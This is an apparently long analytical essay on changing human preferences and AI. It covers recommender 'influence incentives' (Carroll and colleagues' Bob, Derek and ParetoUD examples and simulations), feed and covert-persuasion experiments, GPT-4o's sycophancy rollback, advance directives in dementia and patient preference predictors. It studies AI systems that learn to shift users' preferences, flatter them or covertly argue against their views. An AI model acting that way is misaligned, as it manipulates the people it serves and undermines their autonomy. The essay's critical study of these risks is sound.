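$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(s_0, a_0) + R_{\theta_1}(s_1, a_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1})$$

Here $H$ is the horizon. Recommenders trained over long horizons come close to maximising this sum, with clicks or viewing time as the reward at each step. Even when a recommender doesn't influence users' preferences, it is doubtful that such a sum measures anything good for them. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue in *Like It or Not* that research on recommenders has no coherent account of how people's choices relate to their preferences, or of how their preferences relate to their welfare.

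### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example in the 2024 paper is Bob, whose recommender can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. One showing converts him, and one step without any turns him back. The invented scores for each step are:

| | Bob before conversion | Bob after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | +10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

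Leaving Bob alone for $H$ steps earns $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 at the first step, which he judges before he has changed, and +100 at each later one, for a total of $-100 + 100(H-1)$. Over two steps, converting him earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, converting him earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30. Over ten steps, the totals are 800 and 100. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him.

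Conversion loses 110 points once and gains 90 at each later step. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two states of mind in which the change is permanent. If the long-run average reward is even slightly higher after the change than it could be without it, the best policy over a long enough horizon is to change the person.

They say an objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that maximises it makes the person's reward function develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. By this definition, nobody has to intend the influence. The system only has to learn which actions tend to come before high rewards, and it can do this without representing Bob's mind at all.

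The real-time reward is hard to defend by adjusting Bob's scores, because neither the original Bob nor the converted Bob would have a reason to stop adjusting them. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could score the first showing far below −100 to reflect all the time he would spend converted. The converted Bob could then raise his own scores in the same way.

Adding up the scores also assumes that a point is worth the same from each version of a person. Suppose someone originally gives inaction 5 points and influence 0, but once influenced gives them 25 and 20. They prefer inaction in both states, yet over ten steps inaction earns only 50 points, while influencing them at every step but the last earns 185. The system gains by turning them into someone who gives higher scores, much as Netflix's average rating could have risen because people began to use the stars more generously.

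Influence can also be good. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone, and whose AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once energised, she does, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only the scores can give both answers, because the scores are the same in both cases.

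### Why freezing the model fails too

One remedy is to learn the person's reward function once and never change it. The system then gains nothing from the higher scores Bob would give if he were converted. This works if developers learn Bob's reward function before he has seen any conspiracy theories, because the best policy is then to leave him alone.

Freezing the model fails if the developers learn it after the user has been converted. The best policy is then to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest, the system converts him again, because the frozen model still gives +100 for doing so. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, adapting a term that other writers use for fixing the values of a whole society. Their more realistic example is a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a patient's preferences while he still approves of his own unhealthy patterns of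 thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

A frozen model can also give a system an incentive to change someone. In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and score it at −10 for every step. The frozen model still scores that life by his old ambition, so the highest-scoring policy is to make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he becomes.

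In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but would like to drink two. He always falls one unit short of his target, so an assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. This is a complete success by his original standard. But Charlie is now anxious and still missing his target, and he scores the result at −5, compared with −1 for his original situation.

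### Why retraining may not free Bob

Developers could retrain the model on Bob's preferences once a month and freeze it in between. This would help if he changed his mind for his own reasons and the system didn't change it back before the next retraining. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when they ask, he will say he wants more conspiracy theories. The new model will keep him converted until the next retraining, when he will say the same thing. Every measurement would be accurate, and the people running the system might take his repeated answer as good evidence of a settled preference.

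Another remedy is to make the system *myopic*, so that it considers only the next step. This protects Bob if he is not yet converted, because the first showing scores −100 and a myopic system ignores the later gains. It does not help him once he has been converted.

A short planning horizon rules out some kinds of influence but encourages others, which can be harmful. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but leaves people disillusioned with the service. A system that considers only the next click will keep serving it, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

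Retraining can also undo the protection that a short planning horizon gives. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching during that session. That prediction depends on later recommendations in the session, even though the method appears to plan only one step ahead. Each retraining also uses data from the previous version's recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning over the whole session. Real predictions are noisy and users' circumstances change, so nobody knows how far this happens in practice. Still, the frequent retraining that keeps recommenders current may also make them better at influencing people.

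### Eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts

If neither the current preferences nor the original ones are safe to maximise, developers need another rule for deciding whose evaluation counts. The 2024 paper compares eight such rules. The third column shows what each recommends for Bob over three or more steps, if he has not yet been converted.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | What goes wrong |
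|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Convert him | It pays to make people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back | Convert him | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone | It causes lock-in, and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Leave him alone | It gives up on improving on that path, and still makes Derek a poet |
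| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system must not alter how they develop | Leave him alone | It often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Leave him alone | It allows clickbait and keeps converted people converted |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen by the designers | Depends on the choice | Designers must decide which version is right |
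| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leave him alone | A single objection blocks an action |

The final reward is somewhat appealing because people often judge things better in hindsight. But it gives a system the most freedom to influence them. After ten steps of conspiracy theories, the converted Bob scores the whole experience at +1,000, and the original Bob's score of −1,000 is ignored. Carroll and colleagues think reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles this objective, because people judge a language model's answer after reading it. A model can win their approval by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

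The natural shifts reward allows for ordinary change, so it does not hold people to their first preferences. It fails in Derek's case because he would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing. The objective therefore scores everything by that ambition, which leads the assistant to make him a poet.

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most cautious of the eight. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that every version of the person who could come about, under any policy the system might follow, considers the system at least as good as its absence:

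$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the total reward that a person in state of mind $\theta$ would expect from policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. The "Pareto" part rules out a policy that passes if another passing policy is better for some version of the person and worse for none.

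This works well for Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would prefer either one to staying undecided, and so does Taylor now. The system may therefore encourage either career.

For Bob, the rule permits only inaction. The original Bob gives his highest score, +10, to being left alone, so he would object to any policy that sometimes shows him conspiracy theories. The rule also forbids Diana's trainer from nudging her, because the tired Diana objects. The more an action could change someone, the more likely some version of them would object to it.

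Versions of a user who may never exist also get a veto. Suppose the recommender could show Bob careful journalism, which he would enjoy now but would hate if he were a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist version of Bob is reachable because the system could create him, so his objection would block the journalism even if the system never shows Bob a conspiracy theory.

Inaction is also hard to define for many systems. A video feed has to show something, and someone must decide whether the neutral choice is the newest videos, the most popular or a random selection. For these reasons, ParetoUD is more useful as a warning than as a design. If no action passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all. They doubt that one correct objective exists, but they point out that people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose preferences change.

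### Simulated users

The examples of Bob and Derek show that these objectives can reward harmful influence, but not that real systems find and use it. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues used a simulation to test whether recommenders would learn to shift people's preferences. They represented each user's taste as an angle on a circle, with everyone starting near 130 degrees. Users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. The researchers made users' choices more predictable in two regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more reward by shifting their tastes there.

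They trained one recommender to maximise engagement at the next step only and another to maximise it over the whole interaction. They also trained a version of the second that earned part of its reward for recommendations users would have liked with their original tastes, and another part for recommendations they would have liked with the tastes they would have developed after seeing random recommendations. The researchers used those last tastes as a stand-in for natural change. The table shows the average total score over an interaction by each standard.

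| Recommender | Actual engagement | By original tastes | By tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Whole interaction | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Whole interaction, with the extra terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned over the whole interaction got the most engagement and pushed nearly everyone's tastes into one small region. Users got almost nothing out of it, judged by their original tastes. The myopic recommender pushed them less strongly in the same direction. The extra terms largely prevented the shift but reduced engagement by almost 30 percent compared with the same recommender without them, which would be a large loss for a company that earns money from engagement.

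This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce such a strategy without anyone asking for it. It is weak evidence about how often that happens, because the users were simulated and the researchers deliberately chose a set-up in which changing their tastes would be advantageous to the system.

They also showed how a company might check a recommender before releasing it. They trained a model to predict users' tastes from past recommendations and choices alone, then used it to estimate how each new recommender would change those tastes. The estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the one that shifted tastes most. Its combined score on the three standards was estimated at 8.91, but the true score, which nobody could look up with real users, was 6.33.

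### Feeds and political opinions

Field experiments can show whether real feeds change people. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users of X to either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction, though political opinions are only one kind of preference.

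The effects were small but noticeable. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* reports that these users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. In a statement in PsyPost (2026), the researchers said that the effects on opinions were about 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, and that people have used such feeds for years, not just seven weeks. Over that time, the effects might add up or level off.

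The algorithm did not measurably change which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities. This fits the earlier distinction between short-term wants and lasting commitments.

Switching the algorithm off did not produce a matching opposite shift, probably because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them afterwards. This is a real case of the problem that retraining poses for Bob. A system that updates its model of these users will treat the accounts they follow as evidence of what they want, even though an algorithm influenced which accounts they followed.

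The same asymmetry may explain why earlier experiments found no effect. Bocconi University describes a study with Meta during the 2020 US election in which turning off Facebook's algorithm had no measurable effect on political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics*, a 2025 review, reports similar results from 2023, when reducing people's exposure to like-minded sources or reshared posts did not make their views less polarised. If a feed's influence lasts after the feed is removed, removing it for a few weeks will show little of that influence. But Meta's platforms differ from X, so the asymmetry may not fully explain the results.

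None of these experiments shows an influence incentive. X's algorithm increased engagement and changed opinions, but it may have increased engagement simply by showing posts that people react to, and changed opinions as a side effect. To detect an incentive, researchers would need to know whether users became more profitable because their opinions had changed, and whether the algorithm had learned to exploit this.

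### Flattery and covert persuasion by chat assistants

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. That feedback was current, since people liked being flattered at the time, but learning from it made the model worse for them. The episode shows that training on approval can reward the wrong behaviour, but it does not show that the flattery changed anyone's lasting preferences.

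A much larger test of deliberate influence found little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chat assistant and had 3,160 Americans use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some people's assistants to argue against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

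| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |

The 1-point change was too small to distinguish from zero, though the effect on the full scale of three questions was just statistically significant.

One reason for the weak effect is that the assistant seldom had an opening. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was meant to persuade never saw a mention, even though Velez and colleagues had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity does not fully explain the result, because they estimate that the effect on people who did receive the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations offered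 more openings received the arguments more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

The assistant's users were also slightly more likely than others to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. This gives a company that depends on people coming back a reason to limit such influence, just as it has a reason to limit clickbait that leaves users disillusioned. A system that optimizes for the long term might learn to avoid persuasion that users resent.

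The experiment is reassuring about one threat, a company that quietly adds a political instruction to its assistant. It is less informative about influence incentives, because the researchers fixed the topic, direction and restrained style in advance, whereas a system that learns from reward could try many kinds of influence and keep whatever works. It could also concentrate on subjects that come up constantly, such as how much its users rely on it. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. When it presented social media favourably, their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 standard deviations of that shift remained three weeks later.

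There is good evidence that AI systems can change what people think, and some evidence that the changes last. Simulations show that training for long-term engagement can produce a system that changes what people think in order to keep them engaged. The evidence does not yet show that any widely used system has learned to change people's preferences because training rewarded it for doing so.

### Guiding how preferences change

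If a system is bound to influence its users, its developers could try to control how. Kanwal and Tran make this the aim of Constructive Alignment, their 2026 proposal. They object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in real situations, and argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and can be good, as in education. They would have a system maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only by means that satisfy five constraints:

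1. *Inner coherence*: the system must not create too much conflict between someone's immediate wants and their longer-term goals and values.
2. *Reflective endorsement*: the person should not regret what happened when they look back on it.
3. *Bounded influence*: the person's preferences should not move too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
4. *Epistemic integrity*: the system must not make the factual beliefs behind the person's preferences less accurate.
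5. *Empowerment under uncertainty*: the less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

These constraints can separate cases that the scores alone could not. Conspiracy theories would make Bob's beliefs less accurate, so the fourth constraint rules them out even though he would be pleased with the result. A system can encourage Diana to exercise without misleading her. Derek would regret becoming a poet, so the second constraint rules out that change. Charlie's assistant could not exaggerate the dangers of dehydration. The second constraint would be dangerous on its own, because Bob has no regrets once he is converted, but the other constraints limit what a system can do to win his approval.

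For bounded influence, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between the preferences that they expect at time $t$ under the system's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta_t = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

This distance may never exceed a maximum $\delta_{\max}$, and its sum over all steps may not exceed a budget $B$. They describe the first limit as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits how large the distance gets, however slowly it grows. The budget also penalizes changes for lasting. A shift of 0.1 that fades after one step adds 0.1 to the sum, while one that lasts for 100 steps adds 10. This is sensible for belief in conspiracy theories, but it also penalizes a good teacher's influence, which is valuable partly because it lasts.

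The choice of baseline therefore matters greatly. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose preferences come from addiction or discrimination, because leaving those preferences alone may do more harm than changing them.

Some researchers already change feeds to influence attitudes for the better. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes an experiment with 9,386 social media users that tested five ways of re-ranking their feeds, four of them designed to reduce political polarisation. Many people would welcome that aim, but the users' preferences do not settle whether it is the right one, so someone has to choose it, just as someone has to choose which version of Bob counts.

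Constructive Alignment is still a sketch. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to represent preferences, how to measure distances between them, and where to set each limit, and they have not tested it on a real system. The field experiments suggest that limiting the size of influence would not be enough. If regulators allowed political opinion to shift by up to 0.05 standard deviations, the limit would rule out X's feed, whose effect may have been accidental, but allow the assistant that secretly argued against its users' views for eight weeks. The assistant might also satisfy epistemic integrity if its arguments were accurate. Reflective endorsement could still rule it out, but probably only if the users found out what it had been doing.

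## Medical treatment: when an earlier preference should still count

Suppose Alice told her assistant to refuse her requests for fast food, for the sake of her health, and she now asks for some. If the assistant should always follow her newest preference, it should order the food, but that would make her earlier instruction pointless, because she gave it for exactly this situation.

Carroll and colleagues point out that if developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, it might learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up eating badly without guilt and approving of how the assistant treated her, though this outcome might have horrified her at the start. The assistant would have partly caused her newest preference, which is a reason to give that preference less weight.

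### Asking to be held to a plan

Alice made a *self-binding* request, meaning she asked someone to follow her present wish even if she later asked for something else. The classic example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song safely. He had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release.

Alice wanted her request to apply even after she had changed her mind. Most preferences don't work this way. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit pointed out that many desires are conditional on their own persistence, meaning that people want something only if they will still want it when the time comes. Someone who likes romantic films, for example, wants to see more of them only for as long as they still like them.

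Such a request should bind a person only if they foresaw the change. Alice did, but a user who once mentioned being vegetarian did not ask an assistant to resist if they started eating meat. The person's aim should also be stable. Alice's health problems give her a lasting reason, whereas someone who makes a resolution during a hangover may abandon it the same day. Finally, there should be a way to revoke the request, since otherwise one mistake could bind someone for life.

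Alice did not say how she could revoke hers, and a well-designed assistant would have asked. She might have chosen to have any change take effect the next morning, since a craving would usually pass by then and a real change of mind would last. Persistence was also the better sign of a changed mind in the kidney experiment.

A later request can override even a carefully made earlier one. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document telling doctors not to give him blood transfusions, even if he later weakens and asks for one. When he is about to die without a transfusion, he pleads for it. Dworkin thinks doctors should give it to him, even if they are confident that he will be appalled the next day.

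The assistant still doesn't have to order Alice's burger. She can place the order herself, whereas the man dies if the doctors refuse the transfusion. A friend who had promised to help with her diet could reasonably refuse too. It would be different if the assistant controlled her bank account and could stop her buying the food.

### Why a later plea can override an earlier decision

Dworkin considers two explanations of why the Witness's plea should override the document he signed. The first is that the document was only ever evidence of what he would want later, and the plea is better evidence. Most preference models treat old data this way. The second is that he is still in charge of his own life and has made a new decision, without which his earlier one would have stood.

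Dworkin changes the example to separate the two explanations. The accident that made the transfusion necessary has also left the man temporarily deranged, and he demands the blood. On the first explanation, doctors should give it to him because he wants it now. Dworkin thinks doing so would violate the man's autonomy, since he never changed his mind while he was able to. Dworkin calls the right to have such earlier decisions respected *precedent autonomy*.

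If Dworkin is right, a system needs to identify the newest preference and determine whether the person was able to replace the old decision when they expressed the new one.

### Margo's directive

An *advance directive* gives instructions for a person's medical care in case they lose the ability to decide. The hardest cases involve dementia. *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* describes the much-discussed case of Margo, who had Alzheimer's and seemed very happy. Dworkin asked what her doctors should do if, while still competent, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other serious illness she developed after getting Alzheimer's.

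Dworkin argues for following Margo's directive because he thinks the point of autonomy is to let people shape their lives by their own values. He doesn't think we respect people's decisions only because they usually know their own interests best, since we also let people smoke when they themselves think they should stop, and let patients refuse treatment so that others can have it. If that were the only reason, Margo's directive would have little force, because she had never experienced dementia when she signed it. On his view, someone who refuses treatment in advance is deciding what kind of life she wants to have led, and a person with severe dementia can no longer make that kind of decision.

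Dworkin accepts that this has harsh consequences. If a patient with severe dementia pleaded for the treatment she had earlier refused, her doctors might have humane reasons to give it, but they would still violate her autonomy.

His other argument concerns what is good for Margo. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that Dworkin separates *experiential* interests, such as enjoying music, from *critical* interests, which are interests in what one cares about actually happening. He thinks critical interests matter more. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, so it makes sense to preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Margo could likewise still have an interest in avoiding a long life with dementia, even though she no longer understands that interest.

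Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, argues that the patient's present interests should limit what a directive can do. *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (Dresser, 2018) points out that people tend to overestimate how badly illness and disability will affect them. Many patients adapt to a life they would once have dreaded. They may also forget the values behind their directives and come to care about other things. Dresser would have doctors and families examine how each option would affect the patient now, and reject those that would cause pain or distress. *Dworkin on Dementia* (Dresser, 1995), a reply to Dworkin, argues that a directive to hasten death should sometimes give way when the patient can still enjoy and take part in life.

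The best reply to Dresser is that a directive need not rest on a prediction of how the patient will feel. If Margo refused treatment because she expected to be miserable, she was mistaken. But if she objected to spending the end of her life with dementia, even happily, her happiness does not prove her wrong. Nor does wanting to eat or stay alive mean she has dropped that objection. *New VSED Advance Directive*, a paper on directives to withhold food and drink in late dementia, argues that people can revoke a directive only if they understand what they are revoking.

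The best reply to Dworkin is that people with dementia often still have values. Jaworska's *Respecting the Margins of Agency* disputes his claim that they can no longer form critical interests. Someone with moderate Alzheimer's may no longer care about independence, which she once valued above everything, but still care deeply about her family. If she is too confused to act on that alone, a carer can help her. On this view, her current values carry authority, and a system would be wrong to dismiss them as symptoms.

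So it matters why Margo signed her directive. If she signed it because she expected to suffer, her doctors should treat her. If she objected to dementia itself, they should still consider the directive, but it probably should not determine her treatment while she enjoys her days. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry argues that a period of dementia at the end can do only limited damage to a life that went well, while her present interest in survival is vital. This argument is much weaker for a patient who no longer enjoys or values anything.

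Some experts would go further in protecting the present patient, at least when the directive requests euthanasia. In *Seeking consensus on dilemmas related to euthanasia in dementia*, a panel of medical, ethical and legal experts agreed that a patient's current wish to live should prevail over the earlier request. Some panellists objected that people who write such requests might not want their later wishes to prevail.

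### Past, present and future selves

Dworkin assumes that Margo, the woman with dementia, is the same person who signed the directive, and admits that many of his conclusions would fail otherwise. Some philosophers think that people survive only as long as their memories and character are sufficiently connected over time. On this view, if severe dementia breaks those connections, Margo's directive is one person's instruction about how to treat somebody else.

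Parfit argued that identity matters less than these psychological connections, which can be stronger or weaker. In one of his examples, a young Russian nobleman plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. Because he fears losing his ideals, he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit suggests that she might feel bound to the young man she promised, and think that the older man cannot release her. Dworkin's argument about the Witness supports granting the older man's request, because he is fully competent and has changed his mind.

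If the connections between a person's earlier and present selves come in degrees, the authority of an earlier wish might too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a related view to Jeff McMahan. On this view, Margo remains the same individual, but her earlier and present selves have less reason to care about each other because so little connects them.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group who have to make a joint decision. The value of an option $a$ is a weighted average of how good it is by each self's standards:

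$$V(a) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, U_i(a)$$

Here $U_i(a)$ is the value of the option to self $i$, and the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. As an invented example, suppose the earlier Margo scores life-prolonging treatment at −50, the present Margo scores it at +20, and both score going without it at 0. If we leave out her future selves, treatment is better only if the present Margo has more than about 71 percent of the weight ($50/70$).

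In this formula, the two sides disagree about the weights. Dworkin would give most of the weight to the competent Margo, and Dresser would give most of it to the patient in front of the doctor. Several of the eight objectives for influential AI systems can also be written as choices of weights. The formula doesn't determine which weights are right. It also requires the two Margos' scores to be on the same scale, which is hard to check when one of them can no longer explain what she values.

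### A system that predicts what a patient would choose

Most people leave no directive, so someone else has to work out what they would have wanted. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Earp and colleagues say that when the best treatment is unclear, relatives predict what a patient would want only slightly better than chance.

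An earlier proposal was to predict patients' choices from surveys of people of similar age, sex and background. Critics objected that this says nothing about the patient's own reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a *personalised patient preference predictor*, which would work roughly as follows:

1. Developers start with an ordinary language model.
2. They train it further on text by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records and answers to questions about hypothetical treatments. They can give medical material more influence by repeating it more often in training than, say, shopping history.
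3. When the patient cannot decide, doctors or relatives describe the situation and ask the model what the patient would choose.
4. Ideally, it also estimates how strong and how certain the preference is, and how the patient would want others to make the decision, including how much say the family should have.

People could decide in advance whether to have such a predictor and what to train it on. For example, someone might exclude social media posts from more than ten years ago because those posts no longer reflect their values. This is a simple way for people to remove outdated preferences from a model that may one day influence life-or-death decisions about their care.

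### Whose preference does it predict?

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say that a patient preference predictor should estimate the preferences a patient held when last autonomous. They reply to critics who think this is a weakness. One critic argues that such a model is static and projects the patient's past forward, so it cannot allow for experiences that transform people, such as a spiritual insight. Others argue that patients predict their own future preferences poorly.

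Earp and colleagues answer that relatives also rely on fixed memories of what the patient used to say. A predictor could include material from the last few weeks before the patient lost capacity, when relatives may not have seen the patient, whereas a directive may be many years old. They also think doctors should ask about the patient's current attitudes where possible, because these can give clues to earlier preferences and may deserve consideration themselves.

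These are good replies for S, who has no present wishes that could conflict with her earlier ones. They help less with Margo, because even a perfect prediction of what she wanted before her dementia would not settle whether her doctors should follow it. Earp and colleagues' main reply to the objection that people predict their own preferences badly is that the alternatives are no better. That supports using the predictor instead of relatives' guesses, but it doesn't justify letting the predictor overrule a contented patient.

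Another difficulty is that, on Dworkin's account, precedent autonomy requires an actual past decision about the patient's current circumstances. It is not enough that a choice would fit the patient's character, because autonomy lets people make their own lives rather than letting others do it for them. On this view, a predictor's answer could be useful evidence about what is good for S, but it would lack the authority of a directive she had signed.

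Earp and colleagues mention a use that would largely avoid this problem. While people are still competent, the predictor could draft an advance directive for them to correct and approve, so that the final document would be their own decision. Reviewing the draft would also give them a chance to notice that an old email no longer represents them.

### Early tests

By April 2026, Earp and colleagues had not finished a detailed prototype of their system, but other researchers had tested related ones. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes models trained on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The models predicted whether each person would want doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped. They were right up to 70.6 percent of the time and were more accurate than the participants' partners.

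How impressive this is depends on how many people wanted resuscitation. If 65 percent did, always guessing yes would be right 65 percent of the time. The paper also describes its accuracy as similar to or better than typical estimates of relatives' accuracy, which suggests relatives do noticeably better than chance on some questions.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could learn preferences from examples. They used 50 simulated patients based on answers from people who had had cancer. After seeing 28 of a simulated patient's choices between two treatments, GPT-4 predicted 20 others with about 70 percent accuracy. In a separate experiment, its accuracy was 53 percent after five examples and 64 percent after ten, and further examples helped little. It did better when the two treatments differed more clearly,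 so it was least reliable on the close decisions where families most need help.

Earp and colleagues are encouraged by a study that simulated 1,052 people from long interviews about their lives. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85 percent as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The share of answers matched was therefore lower than 85 percent if people were not fully consistent. If people repeated 80 percent of their own answers, for example, the simulations would match about 68 percent ($0.85 \times 0.8$).

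None of these studies followed people into dementia or another condition that changed what they wanted, so they do not test the main objection.

### How stable treatment preferences are

Directives and predictors are both more useful if people's treatment preferences last. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, reviewed studies that asked people about end-of-life care more than once. Of the 24 studies with usable figures, 17 found that more than 70 percent of preferences were stable. Refusals of treatment were generally more stable than requests for it, and people who had planned their care in advance had more stable preferences. This supports giving some weight to a considered refusal. Planning may not cause the stability, though, because people with firm views may be more willing to plan.

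Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 newer studies of 5,711 patients and reached a different conclusion. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. These changes often coincided with changes in health, mood or understanding of the illness. The review found no clear evidence that advance planning made preferences more stable.

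The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change, and the more often researchers asked, the more change they found. Wavering alone would produce this pattern. Suppose patients choose between two options and give their usual answer 90 percent of the time. If researchers ask twice, about 18 percent will give different answers. If they ask seven times, about 52 percent will change their answer at least once, even though nobody's underlying preference has changed. Some of the changes were probably real, since patients also learned more about their illness, but the figures don't show how many.

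The kind of preference may matter too. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. Their ratings of how important it was to extend life were stable in only 61 percent of cases, compared with at least 80 percent for five other aims, such as comfort and independence. The study was small, and Murali and colleagues found no general difference in stability between broad goals and specific treatment choices. Still, the ratings suggest that doctors should be especially careful about relying on a patient's old answer about whether they want to live longer.

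People who can still answer should therefore have regular chances to confirm or change their directives. Murali and colleagues go further and recommend that planning prepare patients and families to make decisions when they arise, instead of relying on wishes recorded earlier. That is sensible advice for patients who will be able to take part, but it doesn't help S's family.

### When to keep an older preference

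A system has good reason to follow an older preference over a newer one when all of these conditions hold:

1. The person foresaw the newer preference and decided in advance what should happen.
2. Their reasons for that decision still apply.
3. They have not revoked it while able to understand what they were doing, by whatever method they had agreed to.
4. The newer preference seems to come from a passing state, a loss of capacity or the system's own influence.
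5. Following the older preference would not seriously harm the person as they are now.

Alice's assistant can therefore decline tonight's order. It should drop the rule if she still wants that tomorrow and it hasn't been talking her out of her health worries. Margo's directive may meet the first four conditions, but it fails the fifth if a simple treatment would let her go on enjoying her life. S never made a decision about tube feeding, so a predictor could only help her family guess.

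Most of the preferences that recommenders and chat assistants store do not meet the first condition. For example, someone who gave a submarine film five stars on Netflix in 2001 did not intend the rating to bind their later choices.

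## Language models trained on one period's judgements

Unlike an advance directive, which binds only the person who signed it, the judgements a company uses to train a language model affect millions of users who never made them. Some of those users will hold different views by the time they use the model.

### Where a model's values come from

Developers set how a language model behaves at several points, and at each one they rely on what people thought at the time:

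1. *Training text.* The model first learns to predict huge amounts of text from many decades, and picks up attitudes as well as facts.
2. *Example answers.* Developers then train it to imitate good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.
3. *Comparisons.* Developers train it further on people's choices between pairs of answers, as in RLHF.
4. *Written rules.* Companies write down how the model should behave, and use the document to produce or grade training data.

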